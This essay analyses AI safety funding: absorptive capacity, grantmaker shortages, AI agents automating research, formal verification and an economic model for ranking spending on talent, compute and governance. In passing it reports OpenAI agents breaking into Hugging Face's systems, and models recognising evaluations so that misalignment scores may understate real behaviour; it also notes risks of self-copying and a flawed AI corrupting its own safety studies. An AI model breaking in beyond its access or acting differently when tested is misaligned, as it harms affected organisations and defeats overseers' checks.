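2. Chuzeville reduces these sums to allow for shares that donors can't yet sell, the pace at which they give, and the share that goes to AI safety. From 2028 that leaves $3.68 billion a year from the founders and $3.17 billion from the foundation, or $6.84 billion after rounding. The founders' pool is much smaller but pays out faster.
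3. Funding in 2025 was $0.22 billion, so the 2028 target is 31 times as large.
4. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, or 4.2 times the 2025 figure.
5. The unused money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032. Capacity reaches the target in 2033 and more than double the target by 2035.

The $0.22 billion figure looks too low to be total funding for 2025, since Coefficient alone reports $351 million for that year and the bulletin's total is $566 million. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, because Chuzeville counts "strict" AI safety while Coefficient's figure includes security and field-building. A baseline limited to technical research might well be about $0.22 billion. But the target would then also have to exclude governance, security and training, and donors are unlikely to separate their funding that way.

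The baseline matters because the model calculates capacity as a multiple of it. If the field was already using $566 million in 2025, its capacity in 2028 is 4.2 times that, or $2.4 billion, rather than $0.92 billion. Between 2028 and 2035 the model's capacity grows by about 49% a year on average. Applying that rate to the $2.4 billion gives the second row below.

| Version | Usable in 2028 | Capacity catches up | Unused money by then |
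|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $0.92 billion | 2033 | $20 billion |
| Baseline of $566 million | $2.4 billion | 2031 | $9 billion |
| Same baseline, with existing funders added to the target | $2.4 billion | 2032 | $15 billion |

The last row adds other funders, because the $6.84 billion comes entirely from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. The other funders in the bulletin expect to give about $1.6 billion in 2026, and if they continue at that rate, the yearly target rises to about $8.4 billion. These calculations are rough. Assuming a steady 49% gives a backlog of $22 billion, slightly more than the published $20 billion.

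The corrections shrink the backlog but don't remove it. Even with the larger baseline, the 2028 target is nearly three times what the field could use. The amount on offer is very uncertain, since a change of one percentage point in the founders' stake in Anthropic changes the yearly flow by $326 million. At the listing price, their pledge is worth $112 billion, which would add about $1.6 billion a year to the target if the rest of the model stayed the same.

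This year's giving is a harder test of the capacity estimate. Funders expect to hand out $1.85 billion in 2026, twice the model's estimate of what the field can use well in 2028. Some of that money will be spent over several years. Coefficient's recent commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. But even if grantees spend only half of the total within a year, the field is already at the model's limit for 2028. Either much of this year's money is going to waste, or the field's absorptive capacity (how much it can use before quality falls sharply) is larger than Chuzeville assumed. Nobody has yet published the evidence needed to tell which is true, such as a review of what the largest grants achieved compared with smaller ones.

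### How few grantmakers are there?

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that each new grantmaker on Coefficient's AI teams would move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He wrote that when Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

A former Coefficient grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 with programme leaders and advisers. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the guess and warned that their confidence was low, but others have repeated it widely. The bulletin's staff counts add up to 140, but they include a share of Coefficient's operations and communications staff. Counting only the 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams, and the ten people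 in Longview's AI programme instead of half of Longview's staff, reduces the total to 100. That still includes everyone at some small funders, such as the 12 people at Astralis.

An estimate of 30 full-time grantmakers is too low for late 2026, since Coefficient alone has more than that. The true number is probably between 60 and 100. This excludes part-timers, such as the twelve recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons. With $1.85 billion to give, each full-time grantmaker would be responsible for roughly $18 million to $31 million, compared with $62 million if there were only 30.

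Dollars per grantmaker is a poor measure of overload, though, because a large grant doesn't take proportionally longer to assess than a small one. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. Coefficient gave $160 million in one grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. A funder can give away more money with the same staff by making bigger grants to people it already knows, but it runs out of time to find unfamiliar people and to check that the money is doing good.

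The writer Scott Alexander raised a good objection to Muehlhauser's appeal, saying he could name five organisations that might each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already moves millions after hiring experienced community members for a month or two. If that works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund ought to stop.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still have a funding gap because it wants money from someone other than Coefficient, because its worthwhile uses for more money fall below Coefficient's bar, because it only recently became able to spend more, or because it is waiting for someone to review it. Only the last two reasons reflect a shortage of grantmakers. An organisation that wants other donors is short of independent money. A bar well above zero means that Coefficient sees better uses for its money elsewhere or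 later, so money still has a positive shadow price.

Most of the new hires' time would go into designing projects that don't yet exist and recruiting founders for them, which takes far longer per dollar granted than answering applications. The shortage of grantmakers is also tied to the general shortage of senior people. Muehlhauser conceded that Coefficient can take on only so many early-career staff before it needs more managers.

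### Paying for results instead

Some people think that hiring more grantmakers is the wrong remedy, because it ties the amount of money given to the number of people reading proposals. They would rather have funders name a result and pay whoever achieves it. The usual example is the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft. By 2004, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Advance market commitments work on a larger scale. Donors promise to top up the price of a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2007 governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines, and by 2020 manufacturers had supplied enough for more than 150 million children. Another suggestion is an accelerator that decides on applications within weeks and offers every accepted project the same deal.

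These schemes need a result that outsiders can check, which is often hard to get in AI safety. One participant in the 2023 debate predicted that a large influx of undiscriminating money would fill alignment with projects that contribute nothing, because the field has no reliable signal of progress. Medicine has clinical trials for this purpose. Another participant replied that the problem is less severe where experiments give quick feedback, as in interpretability. On that reasoning, prizes suit security tools, tests for dangerous abilities and methods of verifying agreements better than they suit theories of how to align a superhuman system.

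They also still require judgement, because somebody has to write rules that people can't satisfy with useless work and then examine the entries. Contestants have to pay their own way until they win, which excludes the researchers without savings whom small grants are meant to help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying a middle course with a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections in which AI companies help check one another's security before releasing a model. The fund also spreads judgement more widely by giving around 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve grants quickly.

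### Plenty of money, but not for everything

Small projects can still run short of money in a year when total funding is high. grantmaking.ai, a new scheme run by Manifund, had $1 million to give in 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money covered 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. A few million dollars more would have made a large difference there but very little at Coefficient.

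Political work is short of money for legal reasons. Most AI safety donations go to American charities that can do only limited lobbying. Groups that lobby freely can't offer donors a tax deduction, and a private foundation such as Good Ventures, Coefficient's main backer, can't pay for election campaigns at all, however much money it has. A person can give a candidate for Congress only about $7,000 per election cycle, so raising $1 million for one campaign this way takes at least 143 donors.

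Some organisations that examine AI companies limit the money they accept from those companies and their staff, and the stricter the limit, the less they gain directly from Anthropic's stock market debut. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from the companies.

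Even money that passes these tests may depend on how well the AI industry does. Redwood Research, which is funded largely by grants from Coefficient, helped to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the next tier of donors will hold shares in the companies being investigated. If those shares lose value, the budget for scrutiny will shrink, perhaps just as the companies are cutting corners.

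Relying on one funder also creates gaps. Coefficient accounted for 72% of the bulletin's 2025 total and about 54% of what funders expect to give in 2026. The 2026 figure understates how concentrated funding is, because Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round. When Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work, including many right-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems might be sentient, few other donors could replace it. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' last dollar in AI safety. Coefficient was recruiting donors at the time, but if the estimate is even roughly right, independent money is much scarcer than money in general.

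Some subjects also lack a main funder. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) found that AI safety donors and cybersecurity donors each leave research on AI-enabled hacking mostly to someone else. The forum attributes this gap more to how money reaches researchers than to the amount.

Whether these restrictions create a shortage depends on how the unrestricted donors respond. Suppose evaluators and lobbyists need $300 million a year that can't come from AI wealth, and everything else needs $1.5 billion (all figures invented). Donors with AI shares give $1.5 billion and other donors give $500 million, so total giving exceeds total need by $200 million. If the other donors leave general research to the AI money, the restricted work gets all it needs. If they keep $400 million in general research out of habit, the restricted work is $200 million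 short despite the overall surplus. A funder with no ties to AI companies can therefore learn more from asking which organisations are turning money down than from the size of Anthropic's pledges.

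## Checking how long a constraint will last

A shortage today matters to a funder only if it will still exist when the remedy takes effect. If a programme needs three years to train junior researchers to lead teams, its funders should ask how short of team leads the field will be in three years. Today's vacancies are a poor guide to that.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one more senior researcher adds 100 units of progress this year, and that this amount halves every year as the shortage eases. A funder can pay for a training programme that delivers ten senior researchers in three years or a scheme that retrains four experienced managers from other fields in one year.

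| Progress by the end of year 10 | Ten researchers, starting in year 4 | Four researchers, starting in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If the shortage stays the same | 7,000 units | 3,600 units |
| If it halves each year | 248 units | 399 units |

The slow programme is worth nearly twice as much as the fast one in the first case and less than two-thirds as much in the second. It is worth more as long as the shortage shrinks by less than about 36% a year. Nobody can forecast a shortage that precisely, but a funder may be able to judge whether the annual decline will be closer to 10% or 50%.

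Shortages can also grow. If donations rise as donors expect but the number of people who can lead projects doesn't, a senior researcher will be worth more in three years than now, which favours the slow programme.

Constraints have changed quickly before. In 2018, 80,000 Hours noticed that some jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting more good applicants than employers could tell apart. It had also begun asking organisations which skills they would need over the next five years. The largest change since then is that AI systems now do some of the research, which few hiring managers could have planned for.

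### How much research can AI agents do?

The most detailed measurements come from OpenAI. Its researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take an unaided person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

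The results varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
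| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The fourth row matters most for AI safety because building tests for models is a large part of the field's work. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% could reflect a change in tasks, since researchers may have given the models different ones as the models improved.

Agents can handle only much shorter tasks under a stricter standard of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks had implied tasks more than 30 times as long.

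Whether a 46% success rate is good enough depends on how easily someone can tell which attempts worked. Suppose a person checks the agent's result on a three-hour task and redoes the task from scratch if the result is wrong. The agent saves time on average if checking takes less than 46% of three hours, or 83 minutes. At March's success rate, the limit was 41 minutes. Agents also often need help during a task. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

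### Do agents relieve the talent shortage or move it?

Agents may relieve the shortage of researchers, and OpenAI has some evidence for this. Several of its teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%.

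The opposing view is that agents make the people who choose directions and check results more valuable. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite the result. Tools that take over junior-level work may therefore raise the standard a junior has to meet, which MATS Research calls the automation paradox. For the same reason, employers expect to hire fewer people for routine technical work and more who can set an agenda.

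A simple model shows how both views can be right. Suppose each project takes 40 hours of a senior researcher's time, to choose the question and check the answer, and 60 hours of a junior's time to do the work. An organisation with 4,000 senior hours and 3,000 junior hours a year completes 50 projects. If agents take over all the junior work, it can complete 100 before it runs out of senior time. An organisation with 6,000 junior hours and the same senior hours already completes 100 without agents, so adding them doesn't increase its total. If agents' work takes ten more hours per project to check than a junior's, relying on them cuts the total from 100 to 80. If agents instead halve the senior time each project needs, the total rises to 200.

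By their own account, most technical safety organisations are short of senior people, so they resemble the second organisation, and it matters most to them whether agents can save senior staff time. The decline of OpenAI's office hours suggests that agents can replace some of the help experienced staff give. Agents have taken over much less of the judgement. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and the company's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas the team had contributed to its latest models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can still need substantial correction.

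Agents may also take up supervision time that juniors need. By mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. A research lead directing that many agents has less time to mentor today's juniors, who are the main source of senior researchers for the 2030s. A programme that trains juniors only to run experiments would prepare them for the part of the job that employers expect to need least.

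Training people in research judgement is a safer bet, but that judgement may not stay scarce either. Some of OpenAI's pretraining specialists said they had worked out solutions jointly with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought their own sense of which ideas deserved attention was still better than the agents', but was not at all sure this would last.

### Automated safety research and the time left to do it

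AI companies also want agents to do safety research. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could work on alignment too. At Anthropic, Claude has led 26% of AI research and development work since August 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). In one week of July, safety projects received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but 12% of the part that agents directed. These figures suggest that agents were already doing a good deal of safety work, but they cover only one week and don't show how useful the work was.

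People's time has not become less important to safety work so far. At OpenAI, the recorded time staff spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers. Some of the growth was a response to July's break-in at Hugging Face, so it doesn't show that automation increases the need for people.

Agents also speed up the development of more capable models, which may leave less time for safety research. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, after examining internal data from mid-August to late October, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI assistance was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano,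 who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

If safety research and capabilities research both double in speed, the work that agents do keeps pace, but training a supervisor still takes three years. Suppose the field expected to need an answer in six years and now needs it in three. Graduates of a three-year programme would have had three years to contribute, but now they finish at the deadline. A funder who takes the acceleration seriously should therefore rate slow remedies lower, even if the shortage they address is getting worse.

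### When AI labour changes tractability

Cheap AI labour can also make a problem more tractable. The clearest example so far is formal verification, which means proving that a program obeys a written specification for every input the specification covers. Ordinary testing checks only the inputs someone tries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

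In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that all 123 came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned OSS-Fuzz's existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Where it found a bug, it could fix the code and write a new proof. One flaw in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

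A separate program called Rocq checked the 180 million lines of proof, so no person had to read them. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Senior people's time therefore no longer limits one step of the work, checking the proof.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. Kleppmann expected this to become the hard part, and Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that it has. Anthropic tested how much knowing what to prove matters, using 21 old bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code and eight by writing informal proofs. When researchers supplied the rule, it found 20 and 21 respectively,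 according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

Models are getting better at working out the rules for themselves. In the version without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by code review and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Recent models remembered most of the older bugs, so the fairer comparison uses the nine that no model recalled. Of those, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. The shortage of specification may therefore be temporary too, at least where models can infer the designers' intent from the source code.

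The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues in early 2025 rated several security problems as important but hard. The table lists informed guesses about how proofs that are easier to produce would affect each problem, based on what a proof can establish.

| Problem | What gets easier | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | Ruling out memory errors in widely used libraries | Dishonest suppliers; components that do harm while meeting their specification |
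| Access control and interface hardening | Proving that the software enforces a written policy | Choosing the policy; stolen passwords |
| Protecting model weights and keys | Checking the code that encrypts and releases them | Insiders and physical theft |
| Confidential computing | Checking firmware and other small, critical programs | Hardware flaws; fitting out data centres |
| Preventing a model from copying itself | Closing bugs in the software that contains it | Models that use permissions their operators gave them |
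| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Very little | Nobody can yet specify what clean weights look like |

The first row is the closest to what Anthropic and Theorem did, so its tractability rating should be the first to go up in a list based on the 2025 ratings. There is also some evidence for the fourth row. In separate tests, AI code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component built into chips, that could have let it run unverified firmware. But the October proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one family of chips in a simulated Linux environment, and data centres run far more complicated systems.

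Even when a program has been correctly proved, its reliability depends on software the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory flaw in the runtime system underneath it. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

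Attackers benefit from the same labour. In under a day and for less than $2,000, Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working attack that gave full control of the machine. Cheaper proofs may therefore let each defender do more without reducing the overall risk.

### Which shortages could come next?

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. These figures don't show that computing power matters less, because they cover only the training of released models, and researchers also need computing power for experiments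 that fail and for the agents themselves.

In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A nonprofit that worked the same way would probably spend more on each researcher's agents than on the researcher. Donors can pay for agents much faster than they can train a supervisor.

Safety teams inside AI companies, by contrast, compete with other projects for the same chips. When OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of what this freed. When a company reuses computing power that quickly, having more of it would be of substantial value.

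Money can't buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released. In May 2026, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was available to about 50 partners but not to the public. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reported that government interventions in 2026 also temporarily cut off access to two of the strongest released models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. Researchers can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but those typically lag 6 to 12 months behind. An independent group that replaces staff with agents therefore depends on companies and governments for continued access to the strongest models. Negotiating guaranteed access is a job for policy specialists, so limits on access could raise the value of governance work.

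Software security already has too few people to check possible vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 of them in 281 open-source projects, but by late May outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 and the projects had adopted 97 fixes. Anthropic blames a lack of people to do the checking, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

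The reviewers confirmed 91% of the 1,900 as real, but Anthropic probably didn't choose them at random, so the rate for the whole set may differ. The model judged severity less accurately. Of the eight flaws with published identifiers that it rated critical, only one kept that rating, often because the danger depended on how people deploy the software, which is hard to tell from the code. A random sample of 400 reports would have taken less of the scarce reviewers' time and estimated the accuracy of the whole set to within about three percentage points.

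Mathematicians have largely solved this problem for proofs. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It runs to about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, but Lean's checker confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the checker's core in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

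Safety research rarely produces a result that a machine can check in this way. Kaplan reported that automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. The lower score may not reflect how the models behave outside tests, because models have also become better at recognising evaluations. If an AI system had also designed the test and written up the result, a hidden flaw in that system could affect every step. Independent researchers could repeat a random sample of such studies, but judging whether an alignment result is sound requires senior people, and there are already too few of them to supervise juniors.

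## Combining the estimates into a ranking: a worked example

The model below combines estimates of talent, tractability and money to rank three ways a funder could spend one more dollar. Its numbers are illustrative.

- L is senior researchers, who choose questions and supervise others.
- K is what money buys quickly, such as computing power and support staff.
- G is governance work, such as drafting standards or advising governments.

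The field starts with L = 1 and K = 4. A unit of K costs $1 and a unit of L costs $8, so the field spends $12 on research, two-thirds of it on senior researchers (L). L and K together produce effective research, E. The funder wants to know how much E would rise with a little more of either. That increase depends on how well one can substitute for the other.

### Two ways to combine people and money

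In case one, L and K are poor substitutes:

E = 2/(1/L + 1/K) = 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6

With one unit of senior researchers, E can never exceed 2, however much computing power the field buys. Writing E as 2LK/(L + K) makes the marginal values easier to find:

∂E/∂L = 2K²/(L + K)² = 32/25 = 1.28

∂E/∂K = 2L²/(L + K)² = 2/25 = 0.08

A unit of L (senior researchers) costs $8, so a dollar spent on L yields 1.28/8 = 0.16. A dollar spent on K yields 0.08, so talent ranks first.

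In case two, substitution is easier:

E = √(LK) = √4 = 2

∂E/∂L = ½√(K/L) = 1

∂E/∂K = ½√(L/K) = 0.25

L now yields 1/8 = 0.125 per dollar and K yields 0.25, so money ranks first. The field's people, equipment and prices are the same in both cases.

In both cases, one more unit of L adds more research than one more unit of K, so L has the higher shadow price. Money ranks first in case two only because L is expensive. Talent would rank first if L cost less than $16 a unit in case one, or less than $4 in case two. On the same figures, someone who could either fill a senior post or donate $10 would add more research by taking the post in case one and by donating in case two.

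### Elasticity of substitution

Both formulas belong to one family, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

E = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is ½ in case one and 1 in case two, where the formula is undefined but its limit is √(LK). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the same function to technology and human skill, and writes the elasticity as 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is −1 in case one and 0 in case two.

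To see what σ means, suppose a research group minimizes its costs, and senior researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing. The group will shift towards computing, and the ratio K/L will rise by about σ × 10%, which is 5% in case one and 10% in case two.

The elasticity σ also determines how fast an input gains value as it becomes scarcer. In this model, one unit of L is worth (K/L)^(1/σ) units of K. The field has four units of K for each unit of L, so a unit of L is worth 4² = 16 units of K in case one and 4 in case two. A unit of L costs 8 units of K. Its value equals its cost when 4^(1/σ) = 8, which gives σ = 2/3, so talent ranks first when σ is below 2/3 and money ranks first when it is above.

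At σ = 0, E equals the smaller of L and K, so adding K once it matches L does not increase E. At the other extreme, L and K are perfect substitutes. One unit of K can replace one unit of L, so nobody would pay eight times as much for L.

People can disagree about σ and still agree on the ranking. The cheapest mix has about 2.8 units of K per unit of L in case one and 8 in case two. The example field has 4, so it has too much K in case one and too little in case two. A field with a ratio of 2 should buy more K in both cases, and a field with a ratio of 10 should add researchers in both. Checking whether a field's ratio falls between about 2.8 and 8 should therefore come before arguing about substitution.

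### What is the real elasticity?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computing over that period, so Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly computing per employee responded. They got an estimate of 2.58, which would make people and computing easy to substitute for each other. But experiments need more computing as the leading models grow. When they counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

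In the example, money ranks first if the elasticity is 2.58, and talent ranks first if it is zero. The data are too limited to show which value is right. They cover 27 company-years, the headcounts include product and operations staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. They also studied AI companies' research in general, and the elasticity between senior safety researchers and support may differ.

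Some theoretical work assumes a low elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models research tasks as complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. That elasticity is between tasks, not between people and computing. Even if it carried over, it wouldn't determine the ranking in the example, because the ranking switches at 2/3, which is inside that range. At σ = 0.6, a unit of L is worth about 10 units of K, so talent ranks ahead of money by about a quarter. That lead is small given how rough the inputs are. It also depends on the formula's equal weights, and if K had twice the weight of L, talent's lead in case one would disappear.

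Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and suggest ways to improve it. The best would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing, but that is expensive. A much cheaper one is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. The example predicts these answers:

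| | Twice the L (costs $8) | Twice the K (costs $4) | Twice both (costs $12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: poor substitutes | 67% more | 11% more | 100% more |
| Case two: easier substitution | 41% more | 41% more | 100% more |

A funder could rank the inputs from these answers without knowing σ. In case one, doubling L brings about 8% more research per dollar and doubling K about 3%. In case two, the figures are 5% and 10%. If the last column shows that a manager expects much less than twice the progress from doubling everything, something the question left out, such as good ideas, is probably holding the group back.

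Budgets provide further evidence. Cunningham and colleagues show that when an organisation minimises its costs, an input's share of spending, as a fraction, equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. The example field spends 67% of its budget on L, which would be the right share if 1% more L raised research by 0.67%. It raises research by 0.8% in case one, so the field should spend more on L, and by 0.5% in case two, so it should spend less. AI safety organisations' real budgets are weaker evidence, because an organisation that can't find senior staff will spend less on them than it would like to.

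### Adding tractability and governance

So far, E measures research rather than the good it does. Multiplying E by θ, the good done by each unit of effective research, gives the value of technical work, θE. Tractability enters the model only through θ; as explained earlier, it is not another input to buy. Governance yields a fixed 0.04 units of good per dollar.

In case one, a dollar now yields 0.16θ if it goes to L, 0.08θ if it goes to K, and 0.04 if it goes to G. L beats G when θ is above 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, and K beats G when θ is above 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. In case two, K beats G when θ is above 0.16, and L beats G when θ is above 0.32.

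| Tractability factor θ | Order in case one | Order in case two |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | L, K, G | K, L, G |
| 0.32 to 0.5 | L, G, K | K, L, G |
| 0.25 to 0.32 | L, G, K | K, G, L |
| 0.16 to 0.25 | G, L, K | K, G, L |
| Below 0.16 | G, L, K | G, K, L |

L stays ahead of K in every row of case one and behind it in every row of case two. The reason is that θ cancels when the two are compared:

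(θ × ∂E/∂L) / (θ × ∂E/∂K) = (∂E/∂L) / (∂E/∂K)

A tractability factor shared by all technical options affects how they compare with options that do not share it, such as governance in this example, but not how they rank among themselves.

The result doesn't require the good done to be proportional to research. Suppose it follows a logarithmic curve, or an S-shaped one where the first efforts achieve little. As long as L and K affect the outcome only through E, an extra bit of research is worth the same whichever input produced it. The slope of the curve cancels just as θ did. (If the slope is zero, every technical option is worth nothing and they tie.)

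Two funders could therefore disagree about how hard alignment is and still agree on whom to hire. Suppose both accept case one, but one thinks θ is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.1. The optimist would spend a dollar on senior researchers, while the pessimist would spend it on governance. But if the pessimist had a dollar restricted to technical research, it should also go to senior researchers, because the choice between talent and computing doesn't depend on tractability.

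An easy mistake is to discount the score for researchers because alignment looks intractable, but leave the score for computing unchanged. With θ = 0.4 in case one, L falls from 0.16 to 0.064 while K stays at 0.08, so computing appears to rank first. Applying the discount to both gives 0.064 for L and 0.032 for K, and researchers still rank first.

### When the factor is not shared

Tractability can affect the choice between talent and money if it differs between research areas and people can't move between them. Suppose case one describes both theory, where θ = 0.3, and evaluations, where θ = 0.9, and each area has the same mix of inputs. The only senior researcher available is a theorist, but the funder could buy computing for evaluations:

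Theorist: 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048 per dollar. Computing for evaluations: 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 per dollar.

Money ranks first overall, although talent ranks above money within each area. If the researcher could do evaluations equally well, a dollar spent on hiring them for evaluations would yield 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.144, and talent would rank first again. Diagnosing tractability by area is therefore most useful when combined with information about who can work in each area.

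Talent leads computing two to one in case one, so computing would need to go to an area at least twice as tractable to close that gap. The five-point ratings in O'Brien's expert survey are too coarse to show whether research areas differ that much.

Tractability may also rise with the number of senior researchers, because they choose better directions for everyone's work. An extra researcher then adds research and makes all the existing research more valuable. Take case two with θ = 0.5, and suppose one more unit of L would raise θ at a rate of 0.3:

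Value of L per dollar = (θ × ∂E/∂L + E × ∂θ/∂L)/8 = (0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.3)/8 = 0.1375

K yields 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so talent now comes first even though substitution is easy. Without the effect on directions, L would yield only 0.0625. The order switches when ∂θ/∂L reaches 0.25, which means that 10% more senior researchers would have to raise the value of each unit of research by about 5%.

That seems possible, though nobody has measured it. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. On this view, setting good research directions becomes more valuable as AI makes the research cheaper to carry out. Africa recommends that funders stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in senior people with good judgement, but has low confidence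 in the recommendation to hire many of them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, also separates the speed of running experiments from "research taste", its term for choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. If AI acquires taste, money can buy some of what senior researchers supply. If each extra unit of K in the last calculation raises θ by 0.02, because it pays for AI systems that choose better projects, then K yields 0.125 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.165 per dollar and ranks first again.

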